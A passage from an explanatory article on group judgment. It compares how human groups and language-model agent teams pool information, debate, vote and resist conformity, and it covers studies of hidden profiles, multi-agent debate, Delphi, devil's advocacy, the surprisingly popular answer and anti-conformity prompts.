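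| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

On the same three tasks, discussion closed 54% of the gap between scores with partial and full information for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in groups, closed 59% of its gap on the full set of tasks. Models that did well alone did not always do well in groups. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than it did with all the facts.

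GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some of them. This selection guaranteed a large gap before discussion, at least for GPT-4.1, but it didn't prevent discussion from closing the gap.

The agents' main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. When the researchers made every agent state all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1 was right 92.6% of the time on 18 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%. Asking for the facts worked less well. On the three tasks in the table, GPT-4.1 was right 36.7% of the time when its agents were told that others might have different information, as Stasser and Titus had told their students, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. Weaker models often agreed on an option before the important facts had come up.

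A more structured discussion helped. In two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. Three models scored 73% to 80% this way on the 18 tasks, which Li and colleagues compare with 4% to 17% without the structure. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 17% without the structure, had scored 55% in ordinary discussion on the full set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

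Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But each group size had its own tasks, and there were only five for groups of seven, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the decline in gains.

### How much debate adds to voting

In multi-agent debate, the agents normally all receive the same question, so they have no private facts to pool. Debate can still help if they find mistakes in one another's reasoning.

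Early results on debate among language models were encouraging. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of the then-current ChatGPT solve problems, read one another's solutions and revise their answers. On arithmetic, one copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of three 69.0% and a debate 81.8%. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, although the difference between voting and debate was about as large as the margin of error. In some debates, all three copies started with wrong answers and finished with the right one, which could not have happened with a vote alone.

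Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting accounted for most of the gains in newer small models. They gave five copies of one model seven tests and tried nine versions of debate. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Best version of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

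For Qwen, the advantage of voting comes from one test of simple arithmetic, on which voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting stayed about two percentage points ahead even without the arithmetic test.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. An urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls may rise or fall, but on average it stays at 70%. If red stands for the right answer and an agent treats each peer's answer as another ball, debate makes the agent no more likely to be right on average. In their tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

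This argument assumes that agents count answers rather than check reasons, so good reasons could still help. But it may explain why a vote after debate can be worse than one before it. If agents copy one another, their individual accuracy may not change, but their errors become more alike, which lowers the effective number of independent votes.

### Debate compared with thinking again

Agents in a debate answer the question several times, while agents in a simple vote answer once, so any benefit of debate could come from the extra attempts rather than from reading what others wrote. To separate the two, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had agents in some teams make the extra attempts without reading their peers' answers.

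Each team consisted of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. The copies answered independently in the first round and revised their answers in two more. The most common final answer became the team's. In the debate condition, each copy saw its own previous answer and those of its nine peers, with their stated confidence and a short extract from their reasoning. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it also saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone affected performance. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

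| Test | Model | One agent | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

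Debate did worse than self-correction in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, mostly because every agent read the output of nine others. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent with room to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, the same score as self-correction, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens.

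Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity for much of this, reporting that agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, is hard to interpret because it may include agents who already held that answer, as the same measure does in some of their other tests. If so, much of it isn't conformity, because on average 87.2% of a Qwen team gave the same answer on this test before any debate. Comparing final agreement after debate and after self-correction gives better evidence. Agreement was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction on MMLU-Hard, and 83.5% and 73.0% on GSM-Hard.

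The researchers also measured how often a team voted down a right answer that at least one member had given. This happened most often with Ministral on GSM-Hard. After debate, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the team chose it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Such a gap doesn't by itself show that debate did harm. On MMLU-Hard, the gaps were larger after self-correction than after debate, probably because ten agents who disagree are more likely to include one who is right, even by chance.

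For Ministral on GSM-Hard, however, the evidence of harm is more direct. Under debate, agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. Self-correction succeeded where debate failed in 100 cases, and in 56 of them most of the team had been right before the debate. Qwen's agents gave up correct answers much less often on these problems, 6.9% of the time under debate and 6.2% under self-correction, so reading peers' answers made little difference to this rate.

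After debating the maths problems, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100, although only 14.4% of their answers were right. The model was already overconfident before its agents saw any peers, when 95.6% of its confidence scores were 100. Debate widened the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making the answers worse. After self-correction, the agents were almost as confident, at 97.9, but 37.3% of their answers were right.

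Debate also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's average confidence was 4.2 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points higher after debate. Training agents to state calibrated confidence might reduce this problem, though the gains in small models have been modest.

Each agent in the experiment saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, perhaps 100 words, which may be too few to reveal a mistake in a long calculation. The results are therefore stronger evidence against unstructured exchanges of short summaries between small models than against debate in general.

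### Stronger models, mixed teams and checkable puzzles

Larger models don't necessarily gain more from debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 58.6% after debate and 63.0% after self-correction. By the last round of debate, an average of 96.5% of each team gave the same answer. Choi's group found that the same model did about equally well with voting and debate on two other tests.

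A model that reasons at length before answering did better. Teams of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, versus 87% after self-correction and 86% with a simple vote. On GSM-Hard, debate scored slightly lower than both. With 100 questions per test, these differences are too small to show reliably which method is best.

Results for mixed teams also varied. A team of five Llama agents and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after self-correction, but on MMLU-Hard it scored 48.0% after debate and 54.5% after self-correction. Teams of Qwen and Llama did slightly worse with debate than with self-correction on both tests. Choi's group tried another kind of variety by giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, the best version of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%,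 but on maths, with a different set of roles, voting was clearly better.

Debate looks more useful in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, November 2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents must work out who is who from what the characters say. Most teams combined three lighter models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. On average, an agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 77% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the figures were 23% and 45%.

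Voting can't explain these gains, because individual agents improved. But no team reworked the puzzles without peers, so reconsidering each character may explain some of the improvement. These puzzles also suit debate, because an agent that doubts a peer's solution can check it against every statement. An agent that knows the right answer to a medical question can't give its peers a similar way to check it.

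Wu and colleagues found that the agents' initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of the final result. Teams without a clear majority at the start also did better, other things being equal. Neither an extra pass through the puzzle nor visible confidence scores made a significant difference. Agents that began in a correct majority almost always stayed with it. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%, but in one mixed team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so less than 4% of the time.

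## Ways to keep judgments independent, and what they cost

Discussion usually doesn't correct a wrong majority, so many remedies act earlier, by collecting answers before people or models influence one another or by making sure that somebody disagrees. Others change how the group counts answers or how each member responds to the rest.

### Answering before seeing what others think

The simplest remedy is to have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment followed a wrong majority much less often after doing this. The written answers also let the group see whether five people who agree each reached the answer separately or four of them repeated the first.

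In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, experts first answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons, and the experts may then revise their own. After two or three rounds, the average of the latest answers becomes the group's forecast. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to a senior colleague or lose face by changing their mind. The experts influence one another after the first round, so the method gives up some independence in exchange for shared information.

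Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted 16 studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a clear improvement, while the other seven found a small one or one that held only under some conditions. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

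Some of Delphi's benefit may come just from answering twice. In two experiments, people who revised their answers without any feedback did at least as well as those who received it. Small language models that revised alone also did better than those that debated. But the feedback given to people in such experiments was often only an average, with no reasons for moving towards it.

In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw the averages of others' forecasts, people who saw others' reasons and people who saw neither. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. The other two groups made larger changes, but these did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright concluded that normative influence moves people more than informational influence but improves their answers less. That doesn't quite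 follow, because people who saw no feedback also made large changes, and they had nobody to conform to.

Feedback can help only if some members know things that others don't. In a 1971 study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate from round to round on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. In a 1990 study whose panellists all had the same information, Delphi was no better than averaging. Rowe and Wright recommend using 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge and asking each to give reasons.

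Delphi takes longer than a single vote, and some experts drop out after each round. If mainly dissenters leave, the panel will appear to converge although nobody has changed their mind. The experts also never talk to one another, so the facilitator has to pass on all the important information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. A facilitator who leaves out a minority's reasons can do as much damage as Dean Rusk did.

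### Sincere and assigned dissent

Separate answers don't help much if everyone starts with the same wrong opinion. Some organisations therefore appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. The Catholic Church created the original post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one, and describes two tests of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money to award in an injury case. Every participant favoured a low award. The researchers had scripted all the messages participants saw from the other three members. In these messages, two members agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out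 of apparent conviction, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested a sincere dissenter and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants who faced a devil's advocate either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of what the advocate was arguing, or knew it was the same. After eight rounds of discussing a management problem, all participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones.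 None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference.

People who weigh only evidence should give less weight to an assigned critic's position, because the critic would have taken it whatever they believed. But this can't explain the result for the advocate who was known to believe the assigned position, since that advocate's opinion and arguments were the same as the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they have no hope of changing that person's position.

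These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show which groups would have made better decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk that did find that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that earlier studies found benefits for groups. An appointed critic may well be better than none, but less effective than a sincere one.

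Nobody can produce a sincere dissenter on demand, but a leader can choose members who already disagree. De Dreu and Weingart mention an experiment in which teams made better decisions when members had preferred different options before the discussion. But Nemeth accepts that dissent causes conflict and dislike, and De Dreu and Weingart cite studies that link conflict to lower productivity and satisfaction in teams, though a little conflict may help.

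### The surprisingly popular answer

A group can also keep the same separate answers and count them differently. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, only a third of a crowd of MIT students got this right, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose also asking people to predict how others will answer. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who think it is expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict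 a high yes vote. The actual yes vote is lower than predicted, so the group chooses "no".

The researchers illustrate this with a model in which voters know that 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and that 67% would if it weren't. Before consulting their own memories, all voters put the odds at 7 to 5 that it is the capital. A yes voter's memory raises these odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, so the yes voter predicts a yes vote of 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or about 86%. A no voter, who is 83% sure that Philadelphia is not the capital, predicts 71% by the same method.

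The table compares this with a similar model of a question whose correct answer is yes, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
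| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two columns have identical votes and confidence but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

Prelec and colleagues tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split nearly evenly. On the 290 questions that also had confidence ratings, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

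A majority can also go wrong because a vote counts shared knowledge again for every voter. When judging the art prices, each professional reasonably took into account that expensive works are rare. Faced with a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority recognised this only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a high price, instead of 50%.

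The proof that the method works assumes a very large group whose members understand how others would vote if the answer were different. It also assumes that, apart from what everybody knows, their evidence is independent. If instead most of a panel has read the same false report, but each reader thinks few others have seen it, the false answer will get more votes than people predicted and the method will choose it. The method also can't find an answer that the group's evidence doesn't support.

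The main practical drawback is that people must also predict how others will vote, which some find hard. Those who guess an even split move the result back towards an ordinary majority vote. Voters can also cheat by predicting little support for the option they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

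### Why telling a model to stand firm has a price

Developers can also tell a language model how to treat its peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested such instructions on the 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. The 19 conditions were one without peers, five with different kinds of pressure from wrong peers, one with correct peers, and twelve that tested six remedies, each once with wrong peers and once with correct peers.

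The table shows how often wrong peers made a model give up a correct answer for theirs:

| Peers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Conformity varied widely between models. With four wrong peers, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat switched 83.7% of its correct MMLU answers to theirs, while Yi-1.5-34B-Chat switched only 1.8%. Models that were more accurate alone conformed less (correlation −0.64), but the number of parameters a model used for each answer made no difference. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between conformity and accuracy was −0.92.

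A dissenter helped these models only when it gave the right answer. When the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer, the rate at which models kept their correct MMLU answers rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and the rate fell in 14 of the 23 models. Asch's students, however, conformed much less even when the dissenter was wrong.

To measure what each remedy costs, Hussain and Nielbo recorded both resistance (keeping a correct answer against four wrong peers) and receptivity (adopting the correct answer from four peers after an initial mistake). Each cell below gives the change in resistance and then the change in receptivity, in percentage points:

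| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One peer gives a different answer that is also wrong | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| "Focus only on the question" | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Told to be a confident, independent expert | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
| Told to change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
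| Reflection (told to reconsider the question) | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Told to reason step by step before answering | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

In the first five rows, all but one of the models had to answer immediately, so even "reflection" gave them no chance to reason first. They had only the peers' answer and their own impression of the right one. An instruction can make a model favour one over the other, but the model can't tell correct peers from wrong ones, so if it trusts itself more, it will reject both more often. On each test, the average results for these five remedies and for no remedy lie close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rises.

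Whether reflection improves accuracy overall depends on how often the peers are right. On MMLU, it saves 7.9 correct answers per 100 cases in which a correct model faces four wrong peers, but prevents 15.3 corrections per 100 cases in which a wrong model faces four correct ones. It therefore raises accuracy only if the first situation is more than about twice as common as the second. If the model and its four peers answered two-option questions independently and were each right 70% of the time, the second would be about 13 times as common as the first. Resisting the peers' answer makes sense mainly when they are likely to share a mistake or when someone may be trying to mislead the model.

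Reasoning was the exception, but only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU into 20 subjects in which a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall, such as history and law. When models wrote out their reasoning on the first group, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither rate clearly changed on the recall subjects. GPQA questions often have derivable answers too, but these models got only 37% of them right alone, so their reasoning was wrong too often to be a good check on anyone's answer.

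The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, so the result is less secure. But a rater who knew only the researchers' written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. It is also unclear how much of the gain in receptivity came from the peers. Only one of the 23 models reasoned when no peers were present, and some of the others would probably have corrected their first answers if they had reasoned without peers.

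Reasoning only partly helped the smaller models that Qu and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. When all their peers gave a wrong answer, the rate at which these models switched from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 63.9% to 36.5% with reasoning. But reasoning also made them less likely to correct wrong answers. The models could still see their earlier reasoning when they answered again, which may have made them repeat their first mistakes.

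### Designing a group

A group should collect separate first answers and keep them, because nobody can recover them once the discussion has started. This takes more effort, since every member has to work through the whole problem instead of dividing it up. First answers also can't reveal a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts point to the wrong option. Asking members to submit their facts and reasons along with their answers would help, though someone then has to read them all. People may also defend a first answer because they have committed to it, but anonymity should make this less likely.

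When members disagree, the group needs a check that doesn't depend on what any of them said, such as running a program, redoing a calculation or looking up a source. Checks take time and money, and some questions, such as which applicant to hire, have no quick one. A strict rule about when members may change their answers can also block good changes. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) tested a system that lets language-model agents change their recorded answers only when a message contains validated evidence. On 200 scientific claims, the system was right 53.0% of the time with this rule and 49.0% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Plain retrieval, in which a model reads relevant passages before answering, reached 61.5%. The rule's checks can establish where evidence came from, but the evidence may still be wrong or misread.

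Members should also know different things and make different mistakes. Different job titles or model makers don't guarantee this, since Kohli's nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. Comparing members' errors on questions with known answers is a better test, but someone has to collect those questions, and the errors may overlap differently on new ones.

Choosing members for variety can also mean accepting less accurate ones, which is worthwhile only up to a point. Three advisers who are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes are right 80% of the time as a group. Three independent advisers who are each right 72% of the time do slightly better, because their majority is right 81% of the time. If they are each right only 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, which is worse than any one of the first three advisers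 alone.
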